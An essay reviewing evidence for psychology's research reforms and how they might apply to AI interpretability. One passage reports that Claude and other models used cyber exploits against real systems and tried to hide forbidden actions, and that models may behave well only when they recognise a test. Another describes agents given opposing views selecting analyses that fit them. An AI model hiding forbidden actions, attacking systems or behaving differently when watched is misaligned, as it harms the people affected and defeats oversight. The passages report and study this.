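From about 2012, psychologists changed how they plan, report and publish studies, though they did not agree on how to get better theories. By 2015, *Psychological Science*, the leading journal of the Association for Psychological Science (APS), was giving articles badges for sharing data and for preregistering hypotheses. After the Open Science Collaboration published its results that year, the journal's interim editor, Stephen Lindsay, predicted in APS's *Report Demonstrates Need for Improved Reproducibility in Psychological Science* that such programmes would make research more reproducible. There was little evidence for this at the time, and there is more now, though it is much better for some reforms than for others.

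### Preregistration

A preregistration is a dated record of a study's hypotheses and analysis plan that researchers make before they see the results. It is meant to prevent p-hacking, forking paths and HARKing. In the café experiment, the psychologist could have chosen among 24 defensible analyses. If she preregisters, she states on a public website that she will keep everyone's scores, reject misspelled words, make no adjustment for age and score the whole list. That leaves one analysis, and because she chose it without seeing the data, her chance of a false positive is 5% again. She can still look at the second half of the list separately, but readers will know she did not predict what she found there.

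Medicine did this first. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials.

Preregistration should prevent p-hacking if a researcher writes a specific plan and follows it, but the most careful comparison of real studies had disappointing results. Researchers matched each of 193 preregistered psychology studies with a similar non-preregistered study from the same year. If preregistration prevents p-hacking, the preregistered studies should have had fewer positive results, but the rate was 69%, compared with 68% for the others. Their effects were somewhat smaller, with an average correlation of 0.29 compared with 0.36, but the difference was not significant.

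The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 people compared with 116 in the others. They also more often justified the sample size with a power calculation (55% against 23%). Higher power produces more positive results, which could have hidden a drop in p-hacking, but adjusting for sample size did not change the finding. Publication bias could also explain it, since a researcher can preregister a study, find no effect and never publish it. Psychologists who choose to preregister may also differ from those who don't. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that preregistration is useless, but it should surprise anyone who expected preregistration to transform the published record.

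Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) had found a much bigger difference, with a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in others. But their preregistered sample included Registered Reports, in which the journal also commits in advance to publishing the study whatever the results.

### Registered Reports

A Registered Report is an article that a journal accepts based on its plan, before the results exist. Peer review has two stages. At stage 1, the psychologist submits her question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, while reviewers can still improve the study. For example, they can tell her that 20 people per group will probably miss an effect of half a standard deviation and ask her to test 64. Once they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the article whatever she finds, as long as she follows the plan and interprets the results fairly.

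At stage 2, she submits the complete article. Reviewers check whether she kept to the plan and whether the evidence supports her conclusions. They can't reject the article because noise turned out to have no effect, or because they have changed their minds about the method. She may add analyses she thought of later if she labels them as such.

Under this system, a null result doesn't hurt her chances of publication, so she has little reason to p-hack and no reason to leave the study unpublished. Rosenthal suggested judging studies by their procedures alone in 1966, long before he described the file drawer problem. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* was the first journal to publish articles this way, from 1976 to 1992. Mainstream psychology journals began doing so in 2013, two years after Bem published his experiments on precognition.

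Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen standard articles that contained the phrase "test the hypothesis". The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Bias may not explain the whole gap. Psychologists may choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses because they know the journal will publish a null result. Many also use the format to repeat findings they already doubt. Of the 71 Registered Reports, 41 were replications, and 39% of those supported the hypothesis, compared with 50% of the 30 original studies. Psychologists who use the format may also be more careful than those who don't.

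Safer hypotheses can't easily explain the 96%, though, since few psychology studies have enough power to reach that rate even if every hypothesis is true. Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as support, which gives a hypothesis with several tests more chances to be supported, but they did this for both groups. The original Registered Reports are the fairest comparison, and the gap is still 46 percentage points. Some of that gap very probably comes from selective publication and flexible analysis, although nobody can say exactly how much.

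Scientists also seem to like Registered Reports. Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 of them to rate Registered Reports and comparable standard articles. They rated Registered Reports clearly higher on rigour and overall quality, and about the same on novelty and creativity. This pattern held even among scientists who were neutral or sceptical about the format.

The main drawback is that stage 1 review usually delays a study by several months. A doctoral student on a short contract may not be able to wait, and in clinical research the journal and the ethics committee can each demand changes that the other then has to approve. Problems like these are probably why the format remained rare for years after journals adopted it. When more than 300 journals offered it, only 94 had published any completed Registered Reports, 591 in total.

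### Open data and code

Sharing data and code lets other people find mistakes and try other analyses, though it does not prevent p-hacking. Psychologists rarely shared either before journals intervened. Kidwell and colleagues (2016) found that under 3% of *Psychological Science* articles reported open data before the journal introduced badges for it in 2014, and 39% did by the first half of 2015.

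*Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science* (Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a reproduction can fail. In a process failure, nobody can repeat the analysis because the data, code or software is missing. In an outcome failure, someone repeats it and gets a different number. Sharing data reduces process failures but can reveal more outcome failures, so a field that starts sharing may look worse for a while.

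Researchers checked 25 articles that had earned open data badges in 2014 and 2015. They could reproduce the main numbers for only nine without help from the authors, and for six more with their help.

Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report a much larger check of the same journal. Over two years, 67 teams reproduced 64 articles from 2024 and 2025, about 44% of those eligible. The teams tried to get the published results both from the original researchers' final, cleaned dataset and from the raw data.

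| Result | From the final dataset | From the raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Fully reproducible | 58.2% | 28.4% |
| Partly reproducible | 32.8% | 34.3% |
| Not reproducible | 9.0% | 37.3% |

Authors had fully shared the final dataset for about three-quarters of the articles, but the raw data for fewer than half. The raw data matter because researchers make many of their choices before they reach the final dataset. If the café psychologist shares a spreadsheet from which she has already removed two people, readers can reproduce her p-value of 0.03 but can't see what it would have been with those two included.

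The teams found at least one coding or reporting problem in about 63% of articles. Most of the problems were minor, but about a quarter of all articles had one that could affect the estimates, their significance or their interpretation. Clear instructions seemed to help a lot. Of the 16 packages with a clear README, 14 were fully reproducible from the final data, compared with about half of the rest. Packages with an unclear README did no better than those with none. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the groups are small and that people who write clear instructions may also write better code.

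Some packages also seemed to have changed after publication, because their authors could still edit the stored files. A reader who finds a discrepancy in such a package can't tell whether it was there when the article came out. Brodeur and colleagues recommend storage that keeps permanent versions, and want journals to ask for the data and code while an article is still under revision.

### Larger samples, more laboratories and fuller disclosure

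Larger samples increase statistical power as a matter of arithmetic, so the case for them needs little evidence about researchers' behaviour. Psychologists were slow to act on this. Nosek and colleagues cite an analysis of 44 reviews of statistical power, which found that the average power to detect a small effect (d = 0.2) was 24% and did not improve from the 1960s to the 2010s.

A single laboratory often can't recruit enough people, so psychologists began to run the same study in many laboratories and pool the results. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested ego depletion this way and could conclude with 95% confidence that its effect on their task was no larger than about 0.15, compared with a published average of 0.62. A single experiment with 40 people per group could not have ruled out effects that small. However, any flaw in the shared procedure affects every laboratory's results, and these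 projects are too expensive for most questions.

Using larger samples has had the side effect of changing how researchers collect data. Sassenberg and Ditrich (2019) found that social psychologists used more participants in 2016 than in 2011, but also ran more studies online and used more questionnaires in which people describe themselves. Observing behavior takes longer than asking people about it, so a psychologist who needs 400 participants is tempted to ask. The larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but the study may measure something less interesting.

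Disclosure rules require the least effort of the reforms. Simmons and colleagues proposed in *False-Positive Psychology* that authors report how they decided when to stop collecting data, along with every measure, condition and exclusion. These rules would have required Simmons and colleagues to disclose the third group and ten other questions in their own study of the Beatles song.

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2016) compared the questionnaires of psychology experiments in the TESS archive with the published articles. About 40% of the articles did not report all the experimental conditions, and about 70% did not report all the outcomes. The reported effects were about twice as large as the unreported ones. This is good evidence of selective reporting, but it is harder to tell whether a disclosure rule fixes it, since an author who forgets a measure can also forget to disclose it, and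 most articles have no archived questionnaire to check them against.

### The paper that said the reforms worked

*High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, November 2023) seemed to show what the reforms could achieve together. Over six years, four American laboratories discovered 16 new effects and repeated each other's studies, using large samples, preregistration and open materials. The replications succeeded 86% of the time, and the effects hardly shrank. One of the researchers called the study "an existence proof" in an announcement from UC Santa Barbara. The Center for Open Science, in a post titled *The Reforms Are Working*, presented the paper as a sign that rigorous methods work even in a field with complicated subjects.

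Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer raised two objections. The first, quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), is that the project could not show what caused the high replication rate. All four laboratories used all the recommended practices, so there was no comparison group. The laboratories had also tried out their hypotheses in pilot studies. If they put forward only effects that looked solid, those effects might have replicated well without preregistration.

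Their more damaging objection, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, was that the project had been designed to test whether effects decline simply because scientists study them, not to measure replicability. Most of the researchers on the project did not think such a decline plausible, or even possible, but they had agreed on a design that could detect it. They found no decline and wrote a paper about replicability instead. It said that they had preregistered their analyses, but they had not preregistered the ones behind the claim in its title.

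*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) reports that the retraction notice cites "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim" and outcomes chosen by people who already knew the data. The authors accepted that their statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed the other concerns.

The success rate of a replication project depends heavily on how success is measured, as Tyner and colleagues showed with their 13 measures, so it matters whether researchers chose the measure before or after seeing the results. The retraction does not mean that the 16 effects are false or that the laboratories invented anything. Several of the retracted paper's authors were leading reformers, including Brian Nosek and Leif Nelson, one of the three psychologists behind the term "p-hacking". If they could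 publish an inaccurate statement about their own plan, busier and less interested researchers will too. But critics could establish the mismatch only because the project had left public records of its original plan.

### Vague plans and broken plans

Such mismatches are common. Brodeur and colleagues' teams checked 50 preregistered articles and found that 42 departed from their plans in at least one way. Of those 42, 17 (about a third of the 50) disclosed none of the changes.

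The plans also left out so much that a psychologist could follow one exactly and still choose among many analyses. More than 90% gave the hypotheses, main outcome, statistical model, sample size and exclusion criteria. But only a little over half named the control variables, fewer than half described how the researchers would clean the data, and fewer than 10% included a correction for multiple tests.

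In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) found the same two problems in a sample of 300 studies. Plans written with more detailed templates were more specific, which suggests that some of the vagueness comes from researchers not knowing what to write down. They recommend better templates, training, and open reporting of any changes to the plans.

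Adherence to preregistered plans and disclosure of deviations may have improved a little. Among 27 preregistered studies that *Psychological Science* published between 2015 and 2017, only two had no deviations from their plans, and only one of the others disclosed all of its deviations. In the new sample, eight of 50 articles had no deviations and 25 disclosed at least some of theirs. The two checks used different methods, so this comparison is rough.

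Deviating from a preregistered plan is often the right choice. The researchers who compared 193 pairs of studies noticed partway through that some preregistered hypotheses predicted no effect, which made the comparison unfair, so they excluded those hypotheses. Readers can judge the change for themselves because the researchers disclosed it and also reported the analysis they had planned, which gave almost the same answer.

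In *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, Mark Rubin (2024) disputes the idea that preregistration shows how severe a test was, meaning how likely it was to expose a false claim. Rubin argues that if researchers may change the plan in response to the data, the true false positive rate is unknown, just as it would be without a plan. This is right about the changed analysis. But if researchers also report the original analysis, its false positive rate is still the stated 5%, and readers can see how much the result depends on the change. Rubin's argument is therefore a strong reason to report both analyses, but a weaker reason not to preregister.

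### Theory and exploration

Aba Szollosi and colleagues (2020) made a more basic objection in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* They argued that a good theory already implies specific predictions, so writing them down in advance adds little, and that a scientist without a theory can preregister an arbitrary guess. If the café psychologist preregisters a hunch that noise harms memory and gets a p-value of 0.03, she still has no explanation for the effect. *Psychological Science Needs to Re-orient from a Data Primacy*, which appeared after the retraction, also argues that psychologists should put theory before data.

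Preregistration can't turn a poor theory into a good one, and few of its defenders claim that it can. It protects the test, which involves choices that even a precise theory leaves open. For example, no theory of memory could settle whether to exclude people who recalled fewer than five words. *The Torture of Straw Men*, a reply to other critics of the wider reform movement, similarly argues that they attack claims reformers don't make and ignore the modest ones they do, such as that researchers should be transparent. It also maintains that there is a sound statistical basis for treating a prediction differently from a pattern found by searching the data.

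Szollosi and colleagues have a stronger case if preregistration gives people false confidence. A preregistration badge means that the authors filed a plan, but readers can easily take it as a sign that the study was worth doing.

Other psychologists fear that preregistration will discourage exploration. In 2016 Susan Goldin-Meadow, then president of APS, published a column called *Why Preregistration Makes Me Nervous*, and others worried that restrictive plans would leave no room for unexpected discoveries. The formal rules let authors report any analysis that they label as unplanned. The worry is that if reviewers treat unplanned findings as second-rate, researchers will stop looking for them or stop reporting them.

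There isn't much sign of this yet. Scientists rated Registered Reports as about as novel and creative as comparable papers, and the 193 preregistered studies attracted slightly more citations than their counterparts, with similar review times. But these studies were already suited to advance planning. In a laboratory where each day's result determines the next day's experiment, a review that takes months would stop the work. Even defenders of Registered Reports say that the format is meant for testing hypotheses and that purely exploratory research needs something else.

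### Who opts out

Simine Vazire, who became editor of *Psychological Science* in 2024, worries less about researchers who preregister badly than about those who share nothing. In *Lessons from Psychology's Replication Crisis*, she writes, "If transparency is optional, incentives will always favor those who opt out". Suppose two psychologists run the same weak study. One shares the raw data, and a critic finds that the result depends on two exclusions, while the other shares only a tidy summary and avoids criticism. A young researcher who sees only the first psychologist criticized will learn not to share.

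Vazire therefore wants journals to require data, code and materials, and to check them. Journals can't rely on reviewers to check them unprompted. She cites a finding that one in eight psychology articles from 1985 to 2013 contained a p-value that grossly contradicted the statistics printed next to it, an error anyone could have found with a simple calculation.

Editors at *Psychological Science* now check that links to data and plans work. The journal has also begun to reproduce the results of many articles before publication. Since the start of 2026, it has compared every article with its preregistration and reported the differences. Brodeur and colleagues' project covers articles from 2024 and 2025, before that comparison became routine. Repeating the project on articles from 2026 and 2027 would be a good test of whether checking that researchers comply works better than only asking them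 to.

Requiring authors to share data also has drawbacks. Some data would identify participants, and preparing files for others to use takes time that well-funded laboratories can spare more easily. These are reasons to allow exceptions that authors must justify, rather than to make sharing voluntary.

Vazire doesn't expect transparency to be enough. It makes errors possible to find, but someone still has to look for them, and psychologists who did look have been called "replication bullies" and "methodological terrorists". It is much easier for a journal to require open data than to get researchers to welcome criticism.

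### Whether recent findings hold up better

If the reforms work, recent studies should replicate more often than older ones. Transparent Replications' *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* (2026) offers an early indication. The project picks recent papers from top journals at random and repeats them with new participants. Of its first 12 replications, 10 (83%) completely or mostly succeeded. The psychologists it surveyed had predicted 55%.

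With only 12 studies, the result is encouraging but could still be luck. If the true success rate were 55%, the chance of at least 10 successes would be about 4%. One paper supplied two of the 12 studies, and another received no rating for replicability. By paper, the count is nine successes out of 11.

Transparent Replications found no clear case of p-hacking and concludes that it has probably become less common. The project compares this with an assumed rate of 40% about 15 years ago, derived from failures in older replication projects. But many of those failures may have come from small samples rather than p-hacking, as Vu and Faridani argue, so its rate may not have fallen as far as the comparison suggests.

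The project rates papers on more than replicability. Seven of the 12 papers had preregistered studies, and five of those had undisclosed deviations. Eight papers contained errors or imprecise descriptions, three of them serious. Seven overstated the importance of their findings, for example by generalizing too far or ignoring other explanations. The project calls this "importance hacking". Psychology's main reforms do little about it, because a study can have a perfect preregistration, a large sample and open data and still draw an inflated conclusion from a modest result.

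Larger datasets don't yet show a clear improvement. Tyner and colleagues found no significant trend in replicability among papers from 2009 to 2018, although most of the reforms had barely spread by then. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of biomedical papers that report p-values, in which the share with at least one significant result has stayed between 94% and 98% since 1998. This measure is crude because most papers report many p-values, but a large shift towards publishing null results should have lowered the share at least a little.

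### Evidence and argument

Larger samples have the firmest support, because their benefit follows from statistical theory and multi-laboratory projects have shown it in practice. Registered Reports have the best evidence of any change to publishing. In standard papers, 96% of first hypotheses were supported, compared with 44% in Registered Reports. That gap is probably too large to be explained by the choice of hypotheses, though no experiment has isolated the cause. Sharing data and code has a narrower but direct benefit, because it lets other people find errors they would otherwise have missed.

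The case for disclosure rules, and for preregistration without a journal's commitment to publish, rests mainly on argument rather than evidence. Some reformers are content with that. Lakens explains in a blog post why he does not expect evidence to persuade him that reform is improving science, and why this does not worry him. Munger, a critic, objects that the reforms Lakens recommends are less value-free than Lakens says and reflect their own ideology.

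Lakens has a point, because we don't need a trial to know that choosing the best of 24 analyses inflates false positives. But we do need evidence to know whether a rule changes what researchers do, and researchers broke 42 of 50 plans, which is a reason to check. Journals could test this themselves. An editor with more suitable proposals than reviewers can handle could pick half at random for review as Registered Reports, let the other researchers preregister in the ordinary way, and a few years later compare how many studies from each group were published and what they found.

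## Which reforms suit interpretability

The argument for bringing psychology's reforms to interpretability has four premises:

1. Readers cannot see many of the choices that a published finding depends on.
2. Researchers and publishers favour positive findings.
3. Nothing outside the literature reliably catches the errors that result.
4. The reforms prevent or expose these errors at an acceptable cost.

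The first three were true of psychology, and the evidence for the fourth is stronger for some of psychology's reforms than for others. Interpretability has the same problem with hidden choices. But its researchers can use their findings in ways that psychologists rarely could, and its experiments are so cheap that some reforms become easier and others become much less useful.

### Hidden choices and missing failures

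Interpretability findings depend on researchers' choices. Mahale got opposite claims about one model from different reasonable settings of a single tool. Researchers often share their code, but this may not show readers all of these choices. Vaccaro (2026) makes this point in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* about the neighbouring field of psychology experiments on language models, where shared code lets others repeat the final analysis but leaves out the prompts, models and settings that the researcher tried and dropped.

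To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The test used nine models, five questions, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of mentioning the anchor and two ways of treating outliers, giving 2,430 combinations. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all show human-like anchoring, and readers would mistake this for a robustness check.

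Some of this spread may be real, because one model can be prone to anchoring while another is not. Vaccaro also offers the numbers only as an illustration. But a paper that mentions only the three models that agree misleads its readers, even if its code runs perfectly.

It is harder to say whether interpretability favours positive findings. Nobody has measured this, and Google DeepMind's team did publicize its negative results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A bias is plausible because the incentives resemble psychology's, but it is unproven. Better controls would help whether or not it exists, while a journal's promise to publish a study whatever its outcome would achieve little if few negative results are going unpublished.

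### Whether use is the better test

Some people think interpretability needs useful tools more than methodological rules, because a tool based on a false finding will eventually fail. Psychologists could believe in ego depletion for years because hardly anyone had to build anything that depended on it. In interpretability, if someone claims to have found a model's feature for honesty, an engineer can turn it up and see whether the model lies less.

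Two leading teams have moved in this direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help advanced AI go well. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in December. That team used to aim mainly for a full account of a network's mechanisms, and now gives more priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

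Lindsey's reasons are practical. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss problems. Claude and other models have also used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Monitors at Anthropic already use tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

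A benchmark measures how useful methods are by giving them all the same task. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) sampled concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features, 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma models. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it. The researchers then compared how well methods detected the concept in a text and how well they steered a Gemma model to include it in its answers.

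| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference in means is a simple method that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Yet it beat SAEs on both tasks, and an ordinary written instruction scored more than five times as high on steering as an SAE feature did. For the steering score, another model rates whether the answer includes the concept, fits the user's request and reads fluently. These ratings are combined so that an answer that fails badly on one of them scores badly overall.

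Wu and colleagues guarded against one kind of flexible analysis. Each steering method could use any of 14 strengths, so they chose the best strength on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half. They also point out that the SAE labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts, which partly explains the poor results. The table supports this for detection, where choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Choosing it this way made no difference to steering, so better labels alone may not improve steering. However, the best feature for detecting a concept may not be the best one for producing it.

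The detection task may also have been too easy. A classifier that only counted words, without looking inside the model, did about as well as the better SAE method. When a language model writes texts to order, their vocabulary probably makes the concept easy to identify.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, also from 2025, tests methods for finding circuits and for locating the variables a model computes with. Lan and colleagues recommend it partly because its organizers keep some test data private, so nobody can tune a method to that data. In its first results, SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating variables.

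These comparisons corrected an error, or at least too much enthusiasm, without preregistration. The third premise is therefore weaker in interpretability than it was in psychology, at least for claims that a tool is useful.

However, a method can work even if its explanation is false. Many Victorian reformers believed that foul air caused cholera, and the sewers they supported reduced the disease by keeping sewage out of drinking water. But the theory was dangerous for choosing a well, because someone who trusted it would have drunk contaminated water that had no smell.

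Interpretability researchers can end up in the same position. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* opens with work by Lindsey's team on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being evaluated. Suppose a model behaves worse after such steering. This could mean that it had been behaving well only because it recognized the test. It could also mean that the added vector weakened the model's caution in general, and that its earlier good behaviour was genuine. The steering result would be the same in either case, but the developers should expect very different behaviour towards real users. Adding random vectors of the same size would show whether almost any disturbance makes the model behave worse, but not whether this particular vector has effects other than suppressing awareness of the test.

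Someone also has to define what counts as working. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. The imaginary researchers claim to have found the responsible components because patching them raises the probability of the label "urgent". But if this probability rises from 20% to 30% while that of "not urgent" rises from 40% to 60%, the model still rates "not urgent" twice as likely, and the patch has not moved the decision. When the imaginary study is audited with a measure that compares the two labels, several supposedly important components turn out to have almost no effect or the opposite effect.

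The turn towards practical work may even make true explanations more important. When investigators ask why a model attacked a real system, they need the explanation itself, and developers may change the model's training because of it. If the explanation is wrong, they may not find out until the next incident. Practical use is a good check on whether a tool is worth having but a much poorer one on whether a proposed mechanism is real, so the case for the reforms remains strong for claims about mechanisms.

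### Preregistration when an experiment takes minutes

A psychologist who preregisters the café experiment still has to find 80 people, so the date on her plan is fairly good evidence that she wrote it before running the experiment. An interpretability researcher could run an experiment in the morning, register the result as a prediction, and repeat the experiment that afternoon. If she used the same prompts, the second run would be certain to confirm the prediction.

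An earlier paper on using language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments, which Vaccaro quotes, concluded that preregistration has little point when an experiment takes "$1 and 30 seconds". Vaccaro concludes the opposite, because high costs used to limit how many versions a researcher could try, and preregistration can provide a similar check when experiments are cheap. Researchers who do meta-analyses face a similar problem, since the studies they analyse already exist, but many now register their plans anyway.

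In Vaccaro's template, researchers give the exact version of the model, the full text of every prompt and the rules for excluding responses. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether those trials shaped the hypothesis, and they have to confirm that data collection has not begun. They can register a rule for adjusting the design along the way, such as using harder questions if the model gets more than 90% of the pilot questions right.

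This would help honest researchers notice and report their own searching. A dishonest researcher can still lie about the pilot runs, as Vaccaro admits, though a public record makes lying riskier. Many psychologists departed from their plans without saying so, which suggests that a plan achieves little unless someone compares it with the paper.

Testing a prediction on new data protects against lucky results much better than registering it does. If a researcher registers a prediction based on a lucky result, it will hold every time on the old prompts, but the luck will not carry over to new ones.

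The value of fresh material depends on its source. New sentences from the old templates help rule out luck but little else. If a colleague writes new templates after the registration date, the researcher cannot have fitted her explanation to them, and she also learns whether it holds for other kinds of sentences.

A benchmark's organizers can hold back the test data and run a researcher's method themselves, so readers don't have to trust her about what data she had seen. The organizers also need to limit the number of attempts, because if she can submit 144 probes and keep the highest score, she is still picking the luckiest one.

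Registering a prediction before the model exists gives the clearest proof that the prediction came before the experiment. Researchers could do this for a company's next open model, or for a small model that they then retrain from a new random seed. But this suits only claims meant to hold for more than one model, since a failure in a new network would not refute a claim about GPT-2 small alone.

Good evidence supports Registered Reports in psychology, but their long review suits interpretability poorly, because models change several times a year and most experiments take an afternoon or less. They make more sense for expensive or disputed questions, such as whether models can detect thoughts that researchers inject. The company that owns the model could agree on a test with its critics, and a journal could accept the plan before anyone runs the test.

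### Multiverse reports and null models

Multiverse analysis is probably easier to adopt in interpretability than it was in psychology. Mahale, working alone, ran 15,840 combinations. Vaccaro suggests that researchers preregister the multiverse itself by listing the models, prompts and settings they will try and a rule for combining the results, and then report all of them. Results from three models named in advance are better evidence than results from three selected from six because they agreed.

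The difficulty is deciding which analyses belong in the multiverse. The spread of results will exaggerate how much sensible people would disagree if a researcher includes poor analyses, as Mahale did with circuits that barely performed the task, and understate it if she includes only settings she knows to be favourable. She can reduce both problems by taking her options from earlier papers and setting a minimum level of performance beforehand. On a very large model, where every run takes a lot of compute, she can vary only the few choices that mattered most in smaller models.

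Null models are the most obvious candidate for routine use. Running one for a probe may take only a few more minutes. For an SAE, it means training a second SAE on a network with random weights, which roughly doubles the compute but needs no new method. Lan and colleagues would say a circuit explanation falls below a minimum standard if it still holds after the labels or weights are scrambled. This rule is sound for claims about what a model has learned, but too strict for findings, such as single-word features, that can matter even if a random network shares them.

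Researchers can also run the opposite control, checking whether their method finds a mechanism they know is there. InterpBench, a collection that Lan and colleagues recommend, contains 86 partly artificial networks with known circuits. A method that misses these circuits probably does not deserve trust on a language model. Finding them is weaker evidence about the method, because people designed these circuits and real networks may be much messier. Psychologists have no comparable test because they cannot create human minds with known mechanisms.

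### Shared code, replications and a place to discuss them

Sharing code takes little effort and should be standard, but it does not guarantee that the code works. Many runs failed in MechEvalAgent's tests, so someone has to try the code. Second Look Research, a group that produces open replications of AI safety research, ran a fellowship for this purpose in the summer of 2026.

Many of the group's more interesting results came from repeating old experiments on newer models. For example, Google's results on how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning also held for GPT-5.5. Replication was often harder than rerunning a script, because some code was incomplete, some used different settings from those in the paper, and some authors had never released theirs. Writing up a replication could take longer than the engineering.

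Once the code works, testing another model may take a single command and cost between nothing and about $5,000, depending on the paper. The group planned to have one part-time undergraduate do this in the autumn. It thinks others don't mainly because there is no reward for it, as a rerun seldom becomes a full paper. Newer models' training data may also include descriptions of an experiment, so they may recognize it, and a different result could then be due only to that familiarity.

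Lan and colleagues propose a permanent platform for such work, where anyone could post a replication, a failed experiment or an objection to a single graph, and others could add to it at any time. Each claim could have its own page, with links to the evidence and assumptions it depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the platform would warn people who followed the claim. Users would also propose guidelines and debate them with evidence, and auditors could later use the ones that survived.

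One of their examples concerns the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). In a forum comment, a researcher described testing it with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, and the researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Most people who read that the circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference will never see this comment. A claim page would put the two results side by side and might prompt someone to work out why they differ.

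Lan and colleagues propose to attract contributors by giving them public portfolios of their reviews and credit for small contributions, as programmers get on GitHub. This might work, since forums and chat servers already host many such discussions. But Lan and colleagues have no users yet, and the quality of such a platform depends on the people who check things on it.

They want guidelines to be minimal, open to revision and useful as reminders, and they warn that a study can pass a checklist without being right. For example, requiring a null model does little good if researchers pick one that any explanation would beat. A better rule would require them to say which rival explanation the null model is supposed to exclude.

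### Freedom to explore

Many interpretability researchers would say their field is too young for these reforms. The best methods of 2022 are no longer the best, and rules written then might have delayed their replacements. Lan and colleagues agree that a new field benefits from starting out free-form, and Vaccaro accepts that some important discoveries about models came from unplanned exploration.

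Lan and colleagues argue that general approaches such as patching and steering will outlast particular techniques, so work on guidelines for them can start now. Vaccaro would let researchers explore as much as they like, provided they label the results as exploratory. A surprising finding becomes more credible if the researcher reports that it was unexpected and then confirms it in a planned test.

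Anthropic's interpretability team already does something like this. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved tool for reading concepts off a model's middle layers. In a one-sentence notice at the top, the team asks readers to treat the results like preliminary ones that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. The researchers still shared their code and a demonstration.

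Labelling a result as preliminary helps only if later papers repeat the label. If the next paper says that researchers "have shown" the result, its readers will not know that it was preliminary. This is a reason for authors to check the status of what they cite, not to explore less. Labelling is one of the easiest reforms to adopt, and the objection that the field is young applies to strict rules about methods, not to honest descriptions of how a result came about.

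### AI agents as analysts

AI agents can now carry out many of these analyses, so both the problem and its remedies take less work. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. For each question, they told 20 agents to hold one view and 20 to hold the opposite. All 40 got the same data and an instruction to analyse it rigorously, with no request for a particular result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

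Agents with opposite views reached different conclusions on all four questions. On immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 teams of human researchers who had analysed the same survey data. Each team had estimated how much support for welfare changes when the share of immigrants rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of teams with opposite views on immigration differed by 2.8 percentage points, and those of agents with opposite views differed by 2.0 points. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link, the agents' gap shrank to 0.8 points.

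The record of every choice the agents made shows the bias building up gradually, an example of the garden of forking paths. In the first round, agents on both sides got nearly the same results but reacted to them differently. An agent with anti-immigration views took a negative estimate as evidence, while one with pro-immigration views suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and tried another model. At the end, each side tended to report a result that suited its view even better than its recent ones had.

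Reviewers could not reliably have caught this. Another AI model found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. In a sample of 40, at least two of the three human experts on each report found no major error in 78% of cases. These numbers suggest that a reader of the finished paper would have found little to object to, but they do not prove that the analyses were good, because the experts often disagreed and saw only summaries. Each report took an agent about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

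The same agents can make selective reporting easier to detect, because they can log everything they try. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 acceptable analyses of the immigration question for about $100 and used them to define an m-value. An m-value measures how unusual a result is among the analyses that people might have run on the same data, whereas a p-value concerns repeated samples of data. They calculate it by doubling the share of the agents' results that are at least as extreme as the reported one in the same direction. If 2% of the analyses gave a result at least as high, the m-value is 0.04.

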